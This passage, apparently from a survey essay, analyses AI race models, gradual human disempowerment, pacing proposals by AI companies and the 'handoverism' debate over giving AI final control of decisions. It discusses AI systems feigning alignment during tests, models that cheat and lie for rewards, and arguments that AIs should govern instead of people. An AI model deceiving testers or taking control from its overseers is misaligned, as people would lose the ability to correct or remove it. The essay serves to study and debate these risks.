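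Both companies would be better off safe once the risk, p, exceeds 13%, because 87% of 68 is about 59. But a company facing a safe rival still gains by cutting corners until p reaches 51.5%, so between 13% and 51.5% both race against their own interests. From 51.5% to 92.1%, either outcome is stable, and above 92.1% only safety is. Companies can therefore race at a risk of one in two even when they would bear the whole loss themselves.

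### The number of rivals and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. The team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

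A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, µ, measures how much skill decides the race. When µ is low, a team can easily win by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal:

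s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose s = 1/5, and the risk is 80%. The risk rises with more teams because each team seldom wins, and so rarely suffers from its own carelessness, while a cut in safety improves its chances as much as before. If enmity, e, falls to 0.5, the risk with two teams drops from 50% to zero.

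The table applies the formulas to teams with an enmity of 1.

| Teams and importance of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how capable they and their rivals are makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader bases its precautions on its lead over the runner-up and takes hardly any if the race is close.

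Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams then make it more likely that a strong team wins, and strong teams have no need to take risks. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust and merging teams would usually reduce the danger. Mergers also concentrate power, which the model does not count as a harm. Nobody can measure µ or e for real laboratories, so the results indicate which changes would help but not how large the risk is.

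A 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives a similar result about the number of firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the result as follows: dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The same paper splits the incentive to race into impatience, the danger each firm imposes on the others, and the contest for the prize. These parts would need different remedies. Liability could make a firm pay for the danger it creates, but the firm would still want to beat its rivals to the prize.

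### When rivals can watch and respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed of development. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

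Let k be the yearly growth in each firm's profits if both race. If both stay level with safety instead, profits grow at g × k and there is no disaster. The firms prefer this only if the effective yearly risk from racing, h, is large enough:

h > (1 − g) × k

If racing would raise profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the top speed, the yearly risk of disaster, h, must exceed 10% for two profit-maximising firms to prefer restraint. At a yearly risk of 8%, they would rather race, even if they could sign a binding agreement not to. The firms in this model lose only their profits in a disaster, so they don't consider the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about this harm would find restraint easier.

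Two firms may fail to restrain themselves even when both would gain from it. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, either can happen, and at high risk, racing stops being an equilibrium. Faster safety research favours restraint, but it never removes the possibility of a race, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

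In this model, secrecy has the opposite effect from the earlier one. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a large lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. The two results are compatible because teams in the earlier model cannot respond to each other, so seeing a rival's progress only lets them learn how close the race is. Firms in this model can respond, so they can use the same information to learn whether the other has broken an understanding. Publishing capabilities is therefore most useful once rivals have some agreement to enforce, and it may do harm before then.

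### Disempowerment without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if every AI does what its users ask. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people to function. They think this dependence may matter more.

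Firms sell coffee because people want it and have wages to pay for it. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and the officials and police who carry out orders can refuse them. Ideas need people to hold them, so beliefs that ruin a community tend to disappear with it.

AI could remove each of these dependencies. A firm that insists on human review loses business to one that does not. People stop training for work that they expect machines to do, which gives employers even more reason to automate. Most people then no longer get their income from wages. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and automated police do not refuse orders. Arguments and ideologies can spread among AI systems even if those ideas harm people.

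People usually look to one institution to restrain another, and they can become dependent on the one that protects them. If a state taxed the AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the arrangement protects people only as long as the state keeps acting in their interest. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and each loss of human influence makes the next one harder to prevent.

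People might grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art than ever and reach wider audiences but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

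The move from relative to absolute disempowerment is the most speculative part of the argument. Someone who owns a tiny share of a vast economy can still buy food, unless food prices rise faster than their income or someone takes their property. The argument depends on showing that one of these would happen. It also depends on AI continuing to advance while human influence declines, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds in several accounts of gradual disempowerment. A society with failing institutions might struggle to build power stations and chip factories, but Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a society whose institutions work well without people, which would not have that difficulty.

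### Oil states and mass armies

The best evidence for the claim about states comes from history. Rentier states live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Their citizens take less part in politics, and the government can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that live on AI revenue to behave similarly. They also argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, on their account, autocratic governments invested in education for economic reasons, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

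Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway was a settled democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Revenue that requires few workers may keep rulers from granting new rights without leading them to withdraw existing ones. Democracies that adopt AI would start from a position closer to Norway's than to that of a monarchy that found oil before it had a parliament. But the comparison with oil understates the danger in another respect. Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, and even the least accountable oil state needs human soldiers and police, whereas advanced AI could end all of these needs.

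The link between military service and voting rights is weaker still. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. The Soviet Union conscripted millions of men and held no free elections. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone. Defenders of the argument can correctly reply that both countries still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, but then no state has ever stopped needing its people in every role at once. The examples make it plausible that dependence on citizens gives them political power, but they don't show how quickly that power would fade if the dependence ended, or whether voters could secure a lasting share of AI wealth first.

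### Arguments that control would not be lost

Some critics deny that AI will become capable enough to displace people in this way, or that people would let it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect much human work to become specifying what AI should do and checking it, with audits and fail-safes to limit damage. They doubt that competition always rewards carelessness, since a company that puts an unsafe product on the road can lose its customers and its licence.

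*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places such views in a wider family called the replacement doctrine. On these views, AI takes over many tasks but does not overturn the economy or the military balance. People keep a role in the economy, though in some versions only as owners and consumers. That last position is close to relative disempowerment, so the disagreement is about whether people could stay in it safely.

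Slow adoption would give people time to notice and correct problems, but it would not remove the incentive to automate. A ministry that automates over thirty years can still end up with no staff able to do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore rests mainly on their claim that checking AI will remain valuable human work. If AI becomes better than people at checking too, companies will have the same incentive to automate that work.

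The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow from animals through people to something near omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in an open letter to Pinker, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if the word is fuzzy. He says that models that are better at translation also tend to be better at forecasting and at long tasks, and cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. He also points out that models have improved a lot since 2019, when Pinker was already doubting that they would.

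Alexander makes the stronger case about capability in this exchange, but it does not settle who would be in control. The need for experiments slows down an AI scientist, as it does a human one. But if the AI designs the experiments and runs the laboratory, people can lose control of research however slowly it proceeds. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker objected more directly to fears of a takeover, arguing that intelligence does not make a system want power. That is a serious reply to the argument that AI would seize control, but it does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires only that firms and governments want the advantages AI offers.

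An essay in the magazine Persuasion (2026) responds to Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the paper on the three doctrines and has called for a treaty banning superintelligence. The essay rejects three assumptions behind his case: that people can measure intelligence and compare it between humans and machines, that AI can improve itself without limit, and that AI will develop its own goals. It describes self-programming computers as the latest step in a long history of programming languages becoming easier to use, and argues that nearly every real process of improvement eventually levels off. It adds, as Bostrom does, that AI could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered viruses and asteroids.

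The point about levelling off helps the essay's argument only if AI levels off before it can replace people, and the essay gives no reason to expect that. Its list of threats supports building capable AI but does not show that people would remain in charge of it. The essay is closer to its opponents on competition than its tone suggests, since it says that society should not leave AI's development to unregulated companies trying to drive each other out of business.

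### Attempts to change the incentives

Racing looks most urgent under what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. It holds that whoever first builds superintelligence, or first automates AI research, will pull so far ahead that rivals can never catch up, and could then easily disarm them. A state that believes this has a high e in the race model, because it sees a rival's victory as little better than a disaster. The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control its own AI. If leaders stopped believing that, they would value winning much less, and the case for racing would weaken.

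*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using deterrence to make racing less rewarding. States would threaten to sabotage any rival's project that seemed close to giving it a monopoly on superintelligence, if necessary by attacking its data centres. The air-defence game shows how this could work. A state gets 12 if it goes ahead alone and 10 if it holds back. If sabotage would cut the 12 to 4, holding back is the better choice when the chance of sabotage is above one in four.

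This kind of threat works only if states detect a dangerous project in time, and a false alarm could start a war. It also works only against things that a rival can see and damage, so it cannot deter a government from slowly handing over the work of its welfare offices to software.

Other proposals rely on agreed limits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom and said Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top" by showing that careful companies can succeed. More than 1,300 computer scientists then signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing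 down. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

Amodei's second essay, from 30 November, proposed legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and the government could block unsafe models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and could advance further only if its safety measures kept up. Amodei rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a ban on superintelligence.

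Acting alone, Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and it plans to try a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the postponement, since only Anthropic knew the original date. It also quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that safety measures could make the company lose ground to competitors. Companies have legal reasons to list every possible risk in a prospectus, but the race models do predict this one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the broader criticism that a company must stay near the front to set an example, and that this pushes the others to go faster.

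A country that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead allows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause at once and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. This plan makes sense if the real situation resembles the version of the game with two stable outcomes, in which visible restraint can change what the other side expects. If it resembles the original version, China would do better by continuing.

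President Donald Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he has argued for lighter rules because China could close the gap, and has warned that strict rules would slow American progress. Amodei instead proposes widening the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, then using some of that lead to proceed more cautiously. He also says that voluntary pledges are not enough, because a single company that breaks its word can put the public at risk.

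Some campaigners want companies and countries to stop even if nobody else does. Alexander supports a joint global pause but opposes this demand because, if the race continues, the people most worried about safety will have left it. Mowshowitz replies that resignations and refusals raise public alarm, which makes a joint pause more likely. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would build the dangerous system anyway. In the air-defence game, a state that holds back alone gets 2. Whether it should hold back anyway depends on how likely its example is to change the game.

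Even governments that wanted to slow AI progress would have to decide what to measure. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes a full pause from pacing, which means adjusting the speed of progress to what society can handle, and complains that nobody has worked out how to pace. Mowshowitz reports in early December that OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its models predict text. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who wants people to keep control, thinks this would require a cap on the rate of progress. According to Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak knows of no good way to set one.

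A speed limit on new models would also leave firms and governments free to hand more work to the models they already have. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring human influence directly, for instance by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

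## The argument over handing decisions to an AI that shares human values

People could lose control through competition even if they want to keep it. Some writers argue that people should willingly give up much of it, provided that the AI shares their values. Both supporters and critics call this position handoverism. Others would refuse to hand over control even to such an AI. The disagreement is easier to see if we assume that alignment has succeeded, because that rules out the objection that the AI would turn on its makers.

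Scott Alexander defends handing decisions to an AI that shares human values in *Against Against Handover* (Astral Codex Ten). He defines handoverism as the belief that humans should put their own interests first, and that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests well. He contrasts it with successionism, the belief that AIs should take over even at humanity's expense.

### Better decisions

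Alexander starts from a liberal view of the state as a service provider, which supplies public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, cities would use robots, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He imagines a voter in an American presidential election choosing between four human politicians and a perfectly aligned successor to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The AI cannot lie, wants nothing for itself, agrees with the voter more than its rivals do, and has sensible views about when to defer to the public. Alexander asks why the voter would choose someone worse, given how many people die because of bad government.

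In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further and argues that AIs should eventually make nearly all important decisions. He expects them to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. He argues that developers can train an AI to be good, whereas evolution was not directed at making humans good, and that some future threats may need a response faster than any person can give. He thinks having AIs only advise human leaders would not be enough, and compares it to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would not improve Carlsen's play.

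Much of his case concerns moral mistakes. Nearly every past society oppressed some group, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, so it would be surprising if ours were the first to have made no comparable error. The possible errors he lists include neglecting the suffering of wild animals and, in future, of digital minds. He expects people would mostly ignore a superintelligence that told them about such errors.

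Disputes in ethics that look academic now could matter enormously to a civilisation able to settle other galaxies. On a view called totalism, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. On critical-level views, an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 10:

| Population | Value on totalism | Value on the critical-level view |
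|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives with welfare 5 | 5,000 | −5,000 |
| 100 lives with welfare 40 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

A totalist would create the larger population, which a critical-level theorist considers worse than an empty world. Bentham's Bulldog thinks humans are unlikely to settle such questions correctly. If moral truths exist, he expects reflective AIs to find them and bring about something close to the best possible world. If they don't exist, the AIs could work out a compromise. For instance, they could act like a parliament with seats divided according to the views people would hold after careful thought, such as 50% totalist, 30% person-affecting and 20% critical-level. He guesses that this compromise would be less than a tenth as valuable as the best world, and that a future without AI guidance would be less than a tenth as valuable as the compromise. On these guesses, keeping humans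 in charge would lose more than 99% of the value available.

These are guesses about worlds nobody has seen. They also depend on an impersonal view, because almost all the lost value would belong to minds that do not exist yet.

The chess comparison also has a weakness. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, so anyone can confirm that Carlsen plays better than a beginner. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs have become better than the best humans at philosophy. But he also expects the most valuable corrections to be the ones that people resist most. A correct recommendation that people found repugnant would look to them much like one from a misaligned AI, so they would be least able to check the most valuable corrections and would have to take them on trust.

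He does not propose handing over to current models, whose preferences he considers too unstable. Before AIs take most critical decisions, he would require:

- strong evidence that they have no hidden aims, from their behaviour or from examination of their internal workings;
- real skill at philosophy, including a willingness to hold views that people do not;
- readiness to revise their values instead of fixing them permanently;
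- preferences that stay consistent unless there is a good reason to change them;
- enough intelligence for the particular decisions they receive;
- a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people and AIs decide together.

### Who would be in control otherwise

A handover looks worse if the alternative is a healthy democracy than if it is a dictator with an army of machines. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Alexander thinks that rulers' need for workers and soldiers restrains them, and that AI could end that need. Somebody would still have to command the military AIs. A president who commanded them alone could stage a coup. If orders needed the agreement of the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, those few people could divide power among themselves. A rule that 51% of voters must approve every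 order with their own cryptographic keys would prevent this, but Alexander doubts that any state would adopt it.

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* makes the same point about any aligned superintelligence, even one built by a democracy. If the head of a project at DARPA, the American military research agency, used such a system to seize power, the system could defeat the army if the president sent it to capture the data centres. Congress would have even less recourse. Democracy would continue only if whoever controlled the AI allowed it.

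Barak, the OpenAI researcher, also worries that power could become concentrated by default. But in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he denies that more intelligent AI means people must accept AI dictators, benevolent or not, or restrict advanced AI to the government and a few companies. He argues that legislators and institutions can still choose how much efficiency to give up for individual autonomy. He is right that greater intelligence does not by itself determine who rules. But this does not settle who should command an automated army, and Alexander's argument is hardest to answer on that question.

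Alexander proposes aligning military AIs to democracy itself, so that they would refuse to take part in a coup whoever ordered it. He calls this a form of handover, because the government would ultimately rest on the AIs' values. The handover would be limited, because an army that only refuses unlawful orders leaves people free to set every other goal. His name for it, "Kemalist AI", recalls the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's republic. That army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 while claiming to protect the state. AI soldiers might likewise have to decide who had won a disputed election, and the people who trained them could have given them a hidden loyalty.

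Bentham's Bulldog proposes two safeguards against power grabs. An international project could build the most influential AIs, or governments could act only on plans that leading models from several companies all endorse, while investigators check for collusion. If the companies trained their models on similar text with similar methods, the models could make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

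### Halfway arrangements

Many people would rather share decisions with AI than give them up. In one of Alexander's proposals, each citizen trains a personal AI representative, perhaps by writing essays or answering a questionnaire. The representative then votes as the citizen would if they were smarter, better informed and able to spend thousands of hours negotiating. This addresses a problem with direct democracy. In California, for example, interest groups can hide large subsidies for themselves in ballot measures with attractive titles, because few voters have time to read the details.

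Citizens could override their representatives, so this plan keeps more human control than an AI president would. But a representative might vote against a citizen's stated opinion on the grounds that the citizen would change their mind if they were better informed. The citizen would then have to either trust a judgement they could not follow or overrule it without understanding the reasons for it.

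Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans govern the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. He argues that most people care little about distant galaxies, so both sides could get nearly everything they want. But the arrangement would last only as long as the stronger side respected it.

He doubts that human control can last in any case, because AIs will become so much more capable that competition will favour whoever lets them decide, as in the air-defence game. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, as saying that handing over is easy to oppose in principle. In practice, roon says, organisations give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals were.

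Political rights for digital minds could also end human control without coercion. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is one of the more promising routes and a natural extension of liberal principles, because he expects digital minds to have morally important interests. But digital minds can multiply much faster than people. There are about eight billion humans, so a company able to run ten billion copies of one mind could create a majority of the world's voters, and whoever owned the computers might then decide elections.

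Some people fear that AIs would lead the future towards values that seem alien today. Bentham's Bulldog replies that values will change over long periods unless somebody locks them in, and that locking them in would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing their beliefs on everyone who came after. On this view, an alien future is not a drawback specific to AI rule. This is a good answer to anyone who wants today's values to last forever. It is less convincing to someone who cares how values change, and who would accept a change their descendants reached through argument but not the same change if a machine made it for them.

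He also wants any early handover to be reversible, through a legal process like a constitutional convention. He does not accept that human control is the safer default, because humans too have kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods. But keeping control is easier to undo than giving it up, since people can usually hand it over later but can recover it only if the AI lets them and they still know how to govern.

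### Checking before an irreversible step

All of this assumes that people know the AI is aligned. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) asks how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. Good behaviour in tests is limited evidence, because a misaligned AI that understood its situation could behave well until it had power.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is misaligned in this way. If a misaligned AI would recognise every test and behave well, passing a thousand tests leaves the chance at 10%. If each test has a 1% chance of exposing it, passing 100 tests lowers the chance only to about 4%. That may be low enough for delegating a hospital budget, because officials can take the work back, but it is a large risk for a permanent transfer of authority over everyone's future. Progress in reading an AI's aims from its internal workings could weaken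 this objection, because researchers would not have to rely on its behaviour.

Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who was speaking for himself, says current methods are far from providing assurance that an AI shares human values. In lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that today's training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. He thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

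Bentham's Bulldog agrees that people should wait until they are confident about alignment, unless the alternative is worse. He sees this as a reason for delay, not an objection in principle, because in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. A powerful AI that had left people unharmed for centuries would be good evidence of alignment, but people would have to take the risk before they could get that evidence.

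*AI 2040*, a scenario from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, is a recommendation for delaying superintelligence, not a forecast. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says the plan aims to replace the race with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. This would give researchers time to solve alignment and governments time to spread the benefits and prevent a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

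The plan in *AI 2040* postpones superintelligence but still ends with it. Its creators think people can slow superintelligence down but cannot prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover so far. Ten more years could produce much better evidence about alignment, and so a stronger case that a handover would be safe, but this would not persuade people who object to handing decisions even to an AI they know is aligned.

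### Self-rule and consent

Human control is instrumentally valuable when it protects other things people care about, and intrinsically valuable if self-rule is itself a right or part of a good life. A guarantee of perfect alignment would remove many of the instrumental reasons for wanting control, because people would have less to protect themselves from, but it would not affect the intrinsic reasons.

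Teslo objects largely to the loss of control itself. She describes a humanity that survives as the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction it no longer decides. She asks what democracy would mean there, and when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work.

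Bentham's Bulldog answers that people already hand power to elected representatives, that few object to barring children from voting, and that nobody thinks the public must vote on which cancer treatments to develop. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only because it leads to good decisions.

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl examined an older version of this argument, which he called guardianship. This idea, that people with superior knowledge should rule, goes back to Plato. Dahl accepted that everyone relies on experts, but a patient can ignore a doctor's advice or find another doctor, whereas guardianship asks people to give up the final decision. Voters can also dismiss their representatives, so Bentham's Bulldog's comparison supports delegation more than it supports a handover. His comparison with children has a similar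 gap, because children eventually get the vote, while a permanent handover would never return it to adults.

Dahl also doubted that any group of rulers would have enough moral and practical knowledge, or could be trusted to use it for everyone's benefit. Much of that criticism would not apply to a superintelligence that really was wise and aligned, but his distinction between taking advice and losing the final say would still apply.

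In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can understand them and take part in making them. A system too complex to follow can undermine legitimacy even if its results are excellent. In the example of the AI that distributes medical research money, a patient group that lost its funding could see the outcome but could not dispute the reasons. Danaher considered resisting such systems and adapting to them, for example by making them more transparent, but was not confident that either would solve the problem.

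Amodei makes a similar argument in political terms. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece and Rome that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but would refuse to trade away legitimacy and self-determination even if it were true. He thinks the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI.

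The comparison with autocracy works best for the claim about legitimacy. Many of the usual reasons for fearing autocrats concern how badly they govern, since autocrats tend to be cruel or greedy and to surround themselves with flatterers. An aligned AI would by assumption have none of those faults, so anyone who opposes autocracy only because autocrats govern badly has no reason in principle to oppose rule by an AI that governs well.

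An aligned AI might notice that people want to govern themselves and let them, which would protect much of what they care about. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if disenfranchising people is wrong, AIs that reason better about morality than humans do would realise it. But the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On his view, people who make their own decisions only because an AI permits it do not rule themselves.

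Alexander's AI president would need a constitutional amendment and would have to win an election. Electing it would still be delegation if voters could remove it at the next election and had human candidates able to do the job. Consent is harder to establish for the version that Teslo believes Alexander prefers. In the passage she quotes, people who are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". A majority could vote for that, but later generations would have no vote and the minority could not opt out. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people cannot use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that justified letting them choose.

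Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even if losing self-rule is a real harm, the number of beings who could benefit outweighs it. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. If AIs would treat those minds better than people would, he reasons, a handover could benefit at least billions of beings for every person who lost political influence. This argument is persuasive only to those who think a large enough benefit can override a right. It also needs evidence that AI rulers would treat digital minds better.

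### The dispute over Anthropic

In late November 2026, these arguments became a dispute between companies. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that many people at Anthropic think superintelligent AI should take over some of humanity's decisions, and that executives at other companies object to this. Critics told Axios that people could forfeit their free will as a result. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* says the Axios report also mentioned an old slide about the company's product plans, which became public through a lawsuit. The slide summed up the better world that Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

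This is weak evidence about the company's present plans. The sources were anonymous and described rivals' objections, and one slide from several years ago does not show what the staff believe now. Axios noted that the critics had not named Anthropic in public. Mowshowitz considers Axios's framing uncharitable at best, since anyone who uses an AI to write software already lets it make some decisions. He takes "top AI executives" to mean mostly OpenAI, and quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who thinks some recent remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were veiled attacks on Amodei over this issue.

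Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He pointed to his earlier essays, in which he called for democratic government of AI and warned against AI companies usurping power. He thinks that warning covers a company that seizes power and gives it to an AI. Mowshowitz agrees that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest exception he found was a slide in a 2023 Anthropic presentation, but it was not Amodei's own statement, and Mowshowitz doubts the company had fully approved it.

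Amodei also separated governing the world from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug from start to finish. He thinks that giving such tasks to AI would often save lives, but he would limit this in some cases. AI that builds its own successors might improve faster than people could adjust. Anthropic had said in early November that it did not expect that Claude could safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Amodei added that people may not be able to trust an AI's work on alignment, that rapid automation can destroy jobs, and that people may want to keep doing some things themselves.

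Others in the debate have also rejected handover. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz lists in *AI #195* as an opponent of handing the future to AIs, describes handover as a "silent consensus" within the industry. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has denied that this consensus exists and disavowed the view. Teslo, however, reports talking to someone at a large AI company who expected humanity to end up under the permanent rule of a benevolent AI. He did not prefer this outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. Such conversations are evidence that some people in the industry expect a handover, but they don't establish how many.

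Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, raises a different objection to Amodei's answer. It argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a powerful technology at all, whereas the companies ask the public only how to adjust it. Anthropic once worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to gather the views of about 1,000 Americans on Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave, but the company remained free to decide what to do with the answers. Amodei has suggested that elected governments could have a say in that document, though not yet, because legislatures are slow. He has also told CBS that a combination of democratic governments might eventually provide some form of joint oversight. People who reject rule by AI can therefore still disagree about who should have authority over it now.

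### Limiting how far AI exceeds people

In a statement published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI argued that people must remain in control of the future. The company reasoned that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. People who cannot follow a decision cannot judge whether it serves their goals or say what they would change.

OpenAI proposes limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. All leading companies would follow the same standards, so that the careful ones did not fall behind. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other companies were applying comparable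 standards, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

To measure capability, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a language model predicts text. If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability p₁ for the first word, p₂ for the second and so on up to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the correct word a probability of one half the first time and one eighth the second time, its perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has begun to publish its progress on the measure, even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

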